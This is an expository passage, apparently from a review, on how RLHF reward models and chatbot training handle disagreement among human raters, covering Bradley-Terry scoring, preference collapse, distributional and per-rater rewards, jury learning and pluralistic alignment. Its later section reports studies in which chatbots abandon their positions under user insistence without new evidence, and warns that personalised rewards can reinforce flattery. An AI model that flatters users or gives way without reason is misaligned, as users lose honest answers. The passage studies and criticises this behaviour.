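Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers train a reward model on these choices to give each answer a score, or reward. They then train the chatbot, which this literature calls the policy, to write answers that score highly. Even if the reward model captures the disagreement among raters, training the policy can remove it.

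### How a split vote becomes a score

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as a classifier with two labels. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A and all 100 choices go into the training data, the loss for this pair is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.6, which requires

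r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Pooling the choices therefore preserves the 60-40 split, while taking a majority vote removes it, as with a classifier. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent RLHF systems have used majority labels.

Even without a vote, a single gap of 0.41 applies to everybody, whether all the raters lean slightly towards A or, as in the two-camps example, one camp always chooses A and the other always chooses B.

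### How one answer takes over

In the second stage, developers usually limit how far the chatbot may drift from its starting point. The chatbot maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model,

where a larger β permits more drift. If training works perfectly, the probability of each answer is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(βr). Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and A's score is 0.41 higher:

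| β | How often the trained chatbot gives answer A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 99.97% |
| No limit on drift | 100% |

At β = 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split. But developers set β to control drift, and the procedure gives them no reason to choose 1. If β is large, the chatbot almost never gives the answer that 40% of raters prefer, even when the reward model represents the split perfectly. Training the reward model on raw judgements is therefore not enough to keep the chatbot giving that answer.

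In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call this amplification of the majority "preference collapse", a term from earlier work. They cite several studies in which chatbots' answers became less varied, but did not measure the effect themselves.

### Ranking answers by average win rate

With more than two answers, a single score per answer may be unable to match the shares of raters who prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled training then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of raters who prefer it to another answer.

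At the lowest loss, the model's average predicted win rate for each answer equals the actual one, because otherwise raising or lowering that answer's score would reduce the loss further. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must put the answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

Suppose 51% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, the other 49% rank them B, C, A, and every pair of answers is equally common in the data.

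| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51% against B, 51% against C | 0.51 |
| B | 49% against A, 100% against C | 0.745 |
| C | 49% against A, 0% against B | 0.245 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B. The fitted scores are about 0 for A, 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C. The model therefore predicts that 67% of raters prefer B to A, but the true figure is 49%. A classifier trained only on the choices between A and B would predict that figure correctly.

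B is not an absurd winner, because no rater put it last, whereas 49% put A last. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and reports the standing criticism that it rewards bland ones.

The influence of C is harder to defend, since every rater considers it worse than B. C is in the example only because somebody included it in the comparisons, yet it decides the result. If C made up less than 2% of the sampled answers, A would come first. No amount of extra data would remove this problem. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) checked how often this could happen with real opinions. They estimated scores for the options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. In 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda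 ranking, and in 136 it could change the winner. The options were survey answers, not chatbot replies.

Taking a majority vote on each pair first instead ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. A then comes first because it beats both rivals, provided the vote reliably finds the 51% majority. With panels of three, A would win only 51.5% of the majority votes against each rival, and B would still score highest. The panels would need roughly 460 raters each before A overtook B. As with the ten raters and the disputed phrase, panel size changes the outcome even though opinions stay the same.

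Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 51% pretended to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 0.51 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.49 for B, so their favourite, A, would win.

All of this assumes unlimited data and a separate score for each answer. Real reward models compute scores from the text with shared weights, so changing one score changes others. The survey describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that a simple linear reward model can give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

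### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Pooled training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which harms a minority far more than it benefits everyone else.

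A natural alternative is to maximise the average of all raters' own rewards. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons do not contain enough information to do this, however many there are. Two imaginary groups of raters show why:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| How often raters choose A | Everyone: 60% of the time | 80% of raters: 75% of the time; 20% of raters: 0.1% of the time |
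| Share of all choices that go to A | 60% | 60% |
| Average reward gap in favour of A | 0.41 | −0.50 |
| Chance that one rater chooses A twice | 36% | 45% |

Both groups produce the same anonymous data, but A has the higher average reward in the first group and B in the second. The last row differs between the groups because it links two choices by the same person. Subtracting 0.36, the square of A's share, from that row gives 0 for the first group and 0.09 for the second. These values are the variance in raters' chances of choosing A, the same quantity that repeat answers revealed for classifiers.

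Shirali and colleagues use this to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The data must contain pairs of choices by the same rater, though the two choices can concern different prompts. A second model learns how likely one person is to make both choices, and the variance estimated from it is used to adjust the DPO loss. In an artificial test with 40 possible answers and three types of user, ordinary DPO produced a compromise in the middle, while the corrected version moved towards the answers with the highest average reward.

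Shirali and colleagues tested a more demanding approach on the language model Llama-3-8B. They relabelled a public set of chatbot comparisons as if three types of user had judged them, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium. A reward model trained on anonymous choices ordered 89.6% of test pairs as the average reward would. Training only on choices that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%, and raised DPO from 67.4% to 71.7%. This method needs a judgement from every type of user on every pair and ignores pairs on which they disagree. For more than three types, Shirali and colleagues prove that any DPO-like loss guaranteed to find the right policy must also discard those pairs. In practice, they suggest training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

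In the Bradley-Terry formula, a large gap in reward between two responses means that a person chooses the same way almost every time, even if the choice matters little to them. Someone may always prefer bulleted lists but hardly care about them. The average reward therefore gives extra weight to consistent raters, who need not be the ones with the most at stake. Pell Grant recipients would benefit from this weighting only if they were also unusually consistent.

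### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, needs no identities. The model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An answer that divides people should get a large σ. Another version spreads the probability over a fixed set of possible scores.

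They tested both on comparisons from Anthropic, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The models did not receive the raters' instructions, so the hidden disagreement was between two tasks, not between people's views. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, which indicated that the models were missing information.

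The spread also helped against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. The version with a fixed set of scores did so 32.1% of the time when judged by its average, but only 13.4% when judged by the lowest 1% of its range. The improvement therefore came from judging by the lowest scores, not from the spread alone. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. If the disagreement were between people, judging by the lowest scores would nearly give a veto to whoever disliked an answer most.

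*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, May 2026) proved that comparisons alone cannot determine the normal distributions. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and so does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number. For example, a 60-40 split between two answers implies a gap of 0.36 between their means if both have a σ of 1, and a gap of 3.6 if both have a σ of 10, and the two versions fit the data equally well.

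Multiplying everything by one number leaves the share of explained variation unchanged. But raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so the formula would even allow a different multiplier for each prompt. A developer then couldn't tell from σ alone which of two prompts divides people more.

Fang and colleagues' fix is to add two labels for each answer, which record whether it clears a low and a high threshold of quality. The probabilities of clearing the two thresholds determine both μ and σ. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the lower one and a 50% chance of clearing the higher one, then μ and σ must both be 1. If the chances are 69% and 50%, μ is still 1 but σ is 2. They report better results than other reward models on four datasets, including when the rewards were used to train a chatbot.

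In those experiments, however, the threshold labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. Each answer received one verdict per threshold, based on a single machine score, so the labels don't show how many people would think the answer good enough. The proof shows what threshold labels could achieve if several raters supplied them, but collecting those labels would be more expensive.

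### A vector for each rater

A reward model needs information about a particular person to predict what that person wants. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use an encoder that converts several comparisons by the same rater into a vector. The reward then depends on both the answer and the vector. As in AART, a penalty keeps the vectors close to a common default, but unlike in AART, the encoder computes a newcomer's vector from a few of their choices without further training. The method can also pick the most informative questions to ask.

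Poddar and colleagues report that their reward models were 10 to 25% better than existing ones. PAL, another team's framework, also aims to learn from differing preferences. Halpern and colleagues class it with methods that train separate reward models for groups of raters. Both teams simulated the disagreements in their data, and simulated users stick to clear types, unlike real raters, who contradict themselves.

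Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the vectors can stop carrying any information, which they call collapse. On a simple dataset about liking different pets, the vectors separated two types of user. On more varied data, where users cared about qualities such as honesty or helpfulness, all the users merged into one cluster. The reward model had learned to predict choices from the answers alone and had become an ordinary single reward model. Sparse data and a powerful reward model both make collapse more likely. Even on the pet data, the vectors collapsed with an 8-billion-parameter model but not with a 3-billion-parameter one.

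To test for collapse, the researchers reverse all of a rater's choices and check whether the rater's vector changes. In a collapsed model, it stays the same even though the two sets of choices disagree about everything. Their remedy adds a loss that pushes the vectors for the original and reversed choices in opposite directions, and they report less collapse and better predictions. Developers could run the same test on any reward model that claims to represent individuals, since a collapsed model's overall accuracy may look acceptable when most people agree.

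### Several reward models at once

Halpern and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models that disagree in the same proportions as the raters. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, reward models with 60% of the total weight should too. The method needs several raters per pair but no rater identities. They prove that a number of models proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep the average squared error to ε, however many raters there are. The models need not correspond to real groups of people, because many different populations could have produced the same shares.

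Finding a perfect set of models is computationally intractable in general, so they add one model at a time, training each to correct the remaining error. They tested sets of up to eight on four datasets, one of which used scores from other reward models instead of human ratings. Two to four models were enough to match the shares better than any single model that always sides with the majority.

The single model is a weak baseline because Halpern and colleagues count it as predicting 100% for whichever answer it scores higher. On a 60-40 pair, its squared error is therefore at least 0.16. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 0.41 predicts 60% and has no error on that pair. The set of models may predict shares no better than a model trained on soft labels.

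Its advantage comes in the second stage, when a developer can train one chatbot on each reward model and then choose between the chatbots at random according to their weights, so that about 60% of answers follow one preference and 40% the other. The system could also show users several answers or let them pick a chatbot. Halpern and colleagues did not train these chatbots. They instead had the reward models rank 100 possible answers to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings differed noticeably.

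| Method | Data needed | What it adds to a single score |
|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Anonymous comparisons, plus threshold labels to fix the scale | How much an answer divides people |
| Corrected DPO | Pairs of choices by the same rater | A better approximation to the average reward |
| Vector per rater | Several choices from each rater | Scores for a particular person |
| Set of reward models | Several raters per pair, without identities | Several chatbots that together reflect the split |

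### How reward models score contested pairs

The best evidence on real disagreement comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examines the raw judgements behind two datasets of chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Raters preferred different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where all preferences were slight.

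To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of contested pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common cause (38% of pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2). Raters also disagreed about formatting, ambiguous prompts and, in MultiPref, how to refuse a request. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect raters' individual tastes rather than mistakes. This does not show that those preferences are stable, since some raters may have formed theirs on the spot.

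They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, either on majority labels or on every rater's choice. Using every choice made the Bradley-Terry model less decisive. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, it gave the preferred answer an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.79 when trained on majority labels. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the averages were 0.58 and 0.66.

Training on divided judgements did not help the model recognise disagreement. Zhang and colleagues report that reward models separated the answers in contested pairs about as sharply as in agreed ones. This pattern was somewhat weaker in a model that predicts HelpSteer2's five-point ratings. Its average gap between answers was 1.22 for contested pairs, about halfway between the 1.57 for agreed pairs and the 0.86 for ties. Where raters had strong preferences on both sides, the gap was 1.34.

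The next table shows how often each model scored the chosen answer higher, and its AUROC for finding pairs with strong preferences on both sides (0.5 is chance):

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all choices | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
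| Distributional preference learning | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Zhang and colleagues' version | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

For the Bradley-Terry models, using a small gap between the two responses' scores to identify contested pairs worked no better than guessing. In theory, training on pooled choices should produce small gaps for contested pairs, but the model has to predict from the text alone that people will disagree. A small gap could equally mean that nobody has strong feelings about the pair.

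Zhang and colleagues' version also gives each answer a mean and a variance, but learns from ties and from whether each preference was slight or significant. It treats score differences below 0.5 as ties and those of 1.5 or more as significant preferences. These fixed cut-offs prevent the model from rescaling all its scores arbitrarily, which may partly explain why it did better than the original method. Asking raters how strong their preference is costs little, so this is probably the cheapest improvement available. With an AUROC of about 0.6, many contested pairs still go undetected.

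The same problem affects evaluation, because developers often use a language model to judge which of two chatbots gave the better answer. On MultiPref, such a judge declared a winner for 74% of contested pairs, 73% of pairs raters agreed on and 43% of ties. When raters disagreed over whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge picked the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A chatbot trained to be careful with such requests would lose points for its caution.

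### When several answers are good enough

A comparison forces raters to pick a winner even if they like both answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. One of its examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, so both dates are defensible.

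Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three. Chua and colleagues argue that training on a single winner for each prompt would discard the other acceptable answers.

The 79% reflects how readily participants accepted answers and does not show that they agreed about which ones deserved it. They accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, two or more answers would have passed on about 80% of prompts. Their readiness to accept answers still matters, because they accepted more than one in 70% of cases and a forced choice would have hidden this.

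Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. Standard RLHF does not simply keep one winner. If raters find two answers equally acceptable and choose between them at random, pooled comparisons should give both about the same score, and neither would then displace the other in the second stage. A small but consistent preference is more dangerous, because a large β can turn it into near certainty even though almost everyone would have accepted either answer.

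*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* by Ali and colleagues (2026), which Chua and colleagues also cite, traced these effects through to trained models. It found that the raters' demographics, the way their disagreements are handled, the rating scale and the training method can all change how a model behaves. The choice of raters and the use of majority votes, already known to affect labels in toxicity data, can therefore also affect a trained chatbot.

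### What carries over from classifiers

For a single pair of answers, the Bradley-Terry model is a classifier with two labels, so the arithmetic of soft labels is the same. The experiments are consistent with this, since training on every choice made reward models less decisive. It also did little to help them identify contested items, as with soft labels on the Arabic comments on sexism. The collapse that Kim and Kim describe resembles what happened to rater-specific heads with few labels. In both cases, the model learns little about individuals when each one supplies little data.

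Other findings about classifiers have not been tested on reward models. Rater-specific classifiers predicted dissenting raters worst, and reward models with a vector per rater would probably do the same. But studies with simulated users who never contradict themselves cannot measure how much of the error on dissenters comes from inconsistency. None of the studies discussed here tests whether a reward model is more confident in minority choices because it has learned about the people who made them. One randomly chosen rater per item was enough to correct a classifier's confidence. This should also work for Bradley-Terry models, because the correction is the same operation, dividing all the scores by a constant.

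That correction would not change which answer scores highest, so a chatbot trained to maximise the score without limit would behave exactly as before. Good calibration helps people who read a classifier's probabilities, but nobody reads a reward model's probabilities during the chatbot's training. To find out whether the chatbot still gives answers that a minority prefers, researchers would have to sample many answers to the same prompt from the finished chatbot and compare how often each kind appears with the share of raters who prefer it.

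## Who decides when the system must give one answer?

Keeping raters' raw judgements postpones combining them but doesn't remove the need to. A model with a head for each of 18 raters makes 18 predictions about a new post, and the site still has to remove the post or leave it up. A chatbot has to send one reply, however many reward models its developers trained. Fleisig and colleagues note that even models of many people's opinions typically end up producing a single output. Developers using Single-GT training decide whose view prevails before training, usually by majority vote, while Multi-GT training leaves that decision until afterwards, when somebody can choose a different rule.

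### One post and four rules

In the earlier example, 90% of a minority and 20% of everyone else find a phrase offensive. The minority makes up 20% of the population but, in this case, only 5% of the raters. Suppose a model predicts every judgement correctly, and the site removes a post when more than half of the people it counts object.

| Rule | Share who object | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the raters | 23.5% | Keep |
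| Vote weighted to match the population | 34% | Keep |
| Panel of 12 with six seats for the minority | 55% on average | Remove |
| Protection of the worst-off group | 90% of the minority, 20% of the others | Remove |

The last rule is to find the share of people each decision overrules in the group it treats worst, then pick the decision with the smaller share. Keeping the post overrules 90% of the minority and removing it overrules 80% of the others, so the system removes it. If only 75% of the minority objected, the system would keep the post, so protecting the worst-off group is not the same as giving the minority a veto.

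The threshold is also a choice. If the site removed anything that at least 30% of people found offensive, the weighted vote would lead to removal but the raters' own vote would not. Better predictions cannot determine which rule to use, because all four rules start from the same correct predictions.

### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues built a system that lets the operator of a classifier choose the panel. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4. The 17,280 raters also gave details such as their gender, race and politics.

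The system works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the comment into a vector. A network of the kind that recommends films combines this with vectors for a rater and the rater's groups, and predicts that person's rating.
2. The operator allots the seats on a jury, normally 12, by describing who should fill each one. A seat can go to "a woman", for instance, or to "a Black conservative woman".
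3. The program fills the seats with randomly chosen raters who fit the descriptions and averages their predicted ratings.
4. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the experiment, and returns the median jury's verdict.

Repeating the draw matters because a single jury's verdict depends heavily on who is picked. With six seats for each group in the example above, one jury would vote to remove the post about 52% of the time, tie 30% and vote to keep it 17%. The operator can also vary the seats by subject, with more women judging comments about women, or ask for the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict.

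The predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction per comment. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65, nearly closing the gap with other groups.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online community moderators to fill a 12-seat jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed the juries of 16 of them. Most of the moderators wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to the groups that the sample comments targeted. The share of non-white members on their juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's raters, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. Most reversals concerned divisive comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments whose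 label changed, and 37.2% of the time on the rest.

Some of the 13.6% may reflect differences between the two models' predictions rather than the seats, because the juries used the new model and the comparison used the old one. Running the new model with a jury that mirrored the dataset's raters would have separated the two effects. A seat also gives a group influence only if the model predicts that group's members well. Since rater-specific models do worst on dissenting raters, a seat meant for a dissenter may go to a simulated juror with more conventional opinions.

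### Reweighting the raters

An operator who wants the classifier to match a population can correct the training data instead. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrowed the method from opinion polling. Each group of raters gets the weight

w = P / S,

where P is the group's share of the population and S its share of the raters. The program then copies the labels of under-represented groups in proportion to the weights.

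Suppose a tweet has six labels from group A and three from group B, and each group makes up half the population. The weights are 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B. Only their ratio matters, so the program can multiply both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2, then add one copy of each of B's labels. If one rater from A and all three from B call the tweet offensive, the share of offensive labels rises from 4 of 9 (44%) to 7 of 12 (58%), and the majority label changes to offensive.

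The experiment used 3,000 tweets and two types of simulated rater, one more easily offended than the other. Models trained on an unbalanced mix of raters were worse calibrated, and their calibration error grew as the two types moved further apart. Copying labels reduced the error to about that of a model trained on a balanced mix. F1 scores hardly differed between the models, so a developer who checked only F1 would have missed the problem.

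For hate speech, which made up only about 17% of the labels, copying did not help overall. The unbalanced models were slightly better calibrated than the balanced one over part of the range. Results were more encouraging on tweets where 40 to 60% of raters had chosen the label, and the make-up of the pool matters most for these tweets.

Copying labels adds no new opinions. By the usual survey formula, (Σw)² / Σw², the 12 labels in the example carry as much information as eight independent ones. The nine original labels carried slightly more, so the method reduces bias but adds noise. The developer also needs reliable population figures and truthful answers from raters about themselves. Most importantly, the characteristics used for weighting must be related to the labels. In the simulation, group membership caused all the differences between the two types, which is the best possible case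 for reweighting. Reweighting would probably change little in Orlikowski and colleagues' toxicity data, where real demographic groups predicted labels no better than random groups did.

Unlike a jury, this method fixes the balance before training. Anyone who wants a different population has to train the model again.

### Training for the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied the worst-off rule to chatbots. Its program starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. While training the chatbot, the program repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that reward.

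They used GPT-4 to simulate raters in two groups with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the larger group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing. The next table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained chatbot's answer to the original model's, judging by each group's tastes:

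| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off rule | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward model, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward model, ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The worst-off rule's reward models seem to have been trained on groups of equal size, so its eight-point gain over the middle row is a fairer comparison than its 15-point gain over the bottom row. With two other pairs of groups, the rule led the equal-sized baseline by three points or less. The test had only 50 prompts, so each prompt is worth two points.

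The larger group lost almost nothing, probably because its wishes were compatible with the smaller group's. In a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and the model learned to write reviews that were both. Fleisig and colleagues point out that raters who seem opposed sometimes care about different qualities, so one answer can satisfy them all. But if one group wants the chatbot to answer a risky request and the other wants it to refuse, no single response can satisfy both.

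The method needs a separate reward model for each group, and the number of groups must be fixed in advance. A more serious problem is that it compares scores from different reward models. Raters' comparisons between answers do not fix the level of a model's scores, so raising all of one model's scores can make another group look worse off. Group size also has no effect, so a handful of raters who want abusive answers would steer the training if their average reward were the lowest.

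An operator doesn't have to choose between the average and the worst-off person. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a formula that covers everything in between. If u_i is the value of an answer to person i, then

welfare = [ (1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α)),

where a larger α gives more weight to those who do badly. Suppose one answer is worth 9 points to eight people and 1 point to two others, while a compromise is worth 6 points to all ten:

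| α | Divisive answer | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the average) | 7.4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 1 (the geometric mean) | 5.8 | 6 |
| Infinity (the worst-off person) | 1 | 6 |

The best answer changes just below α = 1. Data about the ten people cannot determine α, because α represents how much inequality the operator will accept. The formula also assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, which is doubtful for ratings and even more doubtful for reward models' scores.

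### Three aims

A chatbot has more freedom than a filter, because a reply can mention several views. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a system can serve people who disagree. It can present the whole range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the ideas a public finds acceptable). It can adopt whichever perspective a user or operator chooses (steerable pluralism). Or it can give each answer as often as some population would (distributional pluralism).

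| Aim | Suitable use | Multi-GT models that serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Range of reasonable answers | Advice on a disputed question | Models of groups, or several reward models, to find the views to include |
| Chosen perspective | Personal assistants, filters for one community | Rater-specific models, including juries |
| Population shares | Simulating surveys | Soft labels or repeated labelling, reweighted if necessary |

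Presenting a range requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if large parts of the population agree with it. A soft-label model can help estimate how many people agree with an answer, but not how well evidence supports it. A loose standard leads to false balance, where a fringe claim is presented as equal to a well-supported one. Presenting a range may need little new technology, though. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to offer several perspectives in a reply, whereas an earlier system had to combine several models and summarise their answers.

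*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adopting a chosen perspective includes personalisation. Someone must then decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad description such as "conservative" can produce a stereotype. A rater-specific model reduces that risk by learning from particular people, but only for people who have supplied labels.

Matching shares is the aim closest to calibration to raters. It suits research on public opinion but is a strange rule for a filter, which would remove a random 34% of identical posts containing the disputed phrase. Ordinary chatbot training tends to work against this aim. In tests from 2024, Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' answers to survey questions and those of the US public, with 0 meaning a perfect match. Further training to make Llama 2 13B a better assistant increased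 its distance from 0.37 to 0.53, and the distance also rose in almost all the other comparisons. *PALMs* (2026) trains a separate model for each of five countries on preference data from their populations. This makes the target explicit, but each national model still has to handle disagreement within its country.

### Should every view count?

Sorensen and colleagues argue for representing people as they are. Many societies consider it good in itself to accept competing values, and people deliberate better when they meet different ideas. And if many institutions rely on a system with one outlook, the same people may lose out at all of them.

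The most serious objection is that some common views are harmful or false, and a system that gives answers in proportion to a population's views will repeat them. Sorensen and colleagues accept this. They would let developers exclude unreasonable answers and refuse to adopt hateful perspectives, and they don't consider every form of pluralism desirable everywhere. This reply is sensible, but it makes the system's answers depend heavily on these limits, and their framework leaves open who should set them.

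In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a floor that no preference may override. An AI system should aim to solve the user's real problem, but only by means that are accurate, honest and lawful. If no answer meets these conditions, it should refuse. Above the floor, they would let systems adapt to local language and customs and to legitimate trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation.

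They support this with evidence that harmful practices and beliefs are common. An estimated 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and an estimated 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. In Lebanon, 54% of citizens had used personal connections to obtain public services. An assistant that adapted to such norms would help people get jobs through connections, which would entrench a system many of them would like to escape. Raters also tend to reward agreement over correction, although people say they want accuracy.

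Critics can reply that the floor is a product of one culture and that nobody voted for it. Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence comes from within a tradition, but argue that the floor differs in kind from the values it excludes, because accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against results, while for views on gender roles we can only count how many people hold them. They add that majorities have often endorsed unjust norms, and that ordinary preference training is hardly democratic when it reflects whichever raters a company happened to hire.

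The distinction works well for false claims about vaccines and for help with bribery, but less well for some of their own examples. By their count, physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions and same-sex relationships are a crime in 67 countries. They define lawfulness as the predictable application of rules, whatever the rules say, so both kinds of law can meet that standard. Evidence that physical punishment harms children makes accuracy relevant, but a preference for marrying within one's caste is not a factual mistake, so excluding it requires a moral premise that the floor doesn't contain.

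Most of the judgements in toxicity data can't be checked against an external benchmark. For example, no benchmark determines whether the tweet "Fragility at its finest" is offensive, so labelling it involves a legitimate trade-off between views, and the operator still needs a way to combine them.

### When adapting becomes flattery

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) warn in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that giving each user a separate answer, which seems to avoid the problem of combining views, can leave everyone hearing only their own opinion. If a chatbot agrees with every user, its answers will reproduce the population's range of views when researchers pool them, but no user will see a view different from their own. The three authors want assistants to point out when a question is disputed and to change position only for a reason.

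The test used 198 invented conversations in which a user expressed an opinion and then, whatever the reply, insisted on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of them. OpenAI's older GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of a subset of 100. Only 18.4% of Claude's changes of position and 11.2% of GPT-4o's rested on a new argument or piece of evidence. Claude held firm most often on factual claims and gave way most often on personal relationships, where no outside fact could support its original answer.

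These figures probably overstate the problem. In a third of the conversations the user was broadly right, so moving towards the user's view was not necessarily a fault. Coders who were unsure why a model had changed its answer also had to record the change as giving in to pressure. And the study tested general chatbots, not models trained on individual raters. The warning is still relevant to such models, because a reward model that learns what one person approves of will reward flattery if that person approves of it.

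Vishwarupe and colleagues ask who decides what counts as a good reason, which is the best objection to their own work. Coders using their scheme, which favours explicit evidence, might classify deference to someone's lived experience as surrender. They suggest drawing coders from a range of traditions, reporting results under several stated standards, or matching the standards of the people who will use the system. These options apply the three aims of pluralism to the evaluators. The reply is candid, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, which is now about how to choose the evaluators' standards.

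Fleisig and colleagues similarly argue that personalisation changes the question to when a system should adapt. Adjusting a scientific explanation to a student's level is helpful, but supporting misinformation that a user already believes is not. Rater-specific models could help if developers used them to predict other people's reactions as well as the user's. An assistant could then write in the style a user prefers and still mention that many others would object.

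### Who chooses the rule?

Fleisig and colleagues describe a spectrum from democratic to expert-driven decisions. Doctors should label medical scans, while everyone in a community has a claim to shape its rules on acceptable speech. Personal experience can also count as expertise, which is a reason to give the targets of abuse extra seats on a jury. Fleisig and colleagues ask developers to choose a point on this spectrum openly instead of defaulting to a majority vote.

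Openness matters because methods such as jury learning can hide who is responsible for a decision. Gordon and colleagues worry that a platform could blame an unpopular decision on its simulated jury, although the platform chose the jurors and which comments to send them. An operator could also pack a jury with racists. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition and a tool that lets anyone try a different jury, so that people affected by the decisions can object, much as lawyers in a US court can challenge the exclusion of a juror. Kazeev and Phan likewise want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons and let outsiders contest it.

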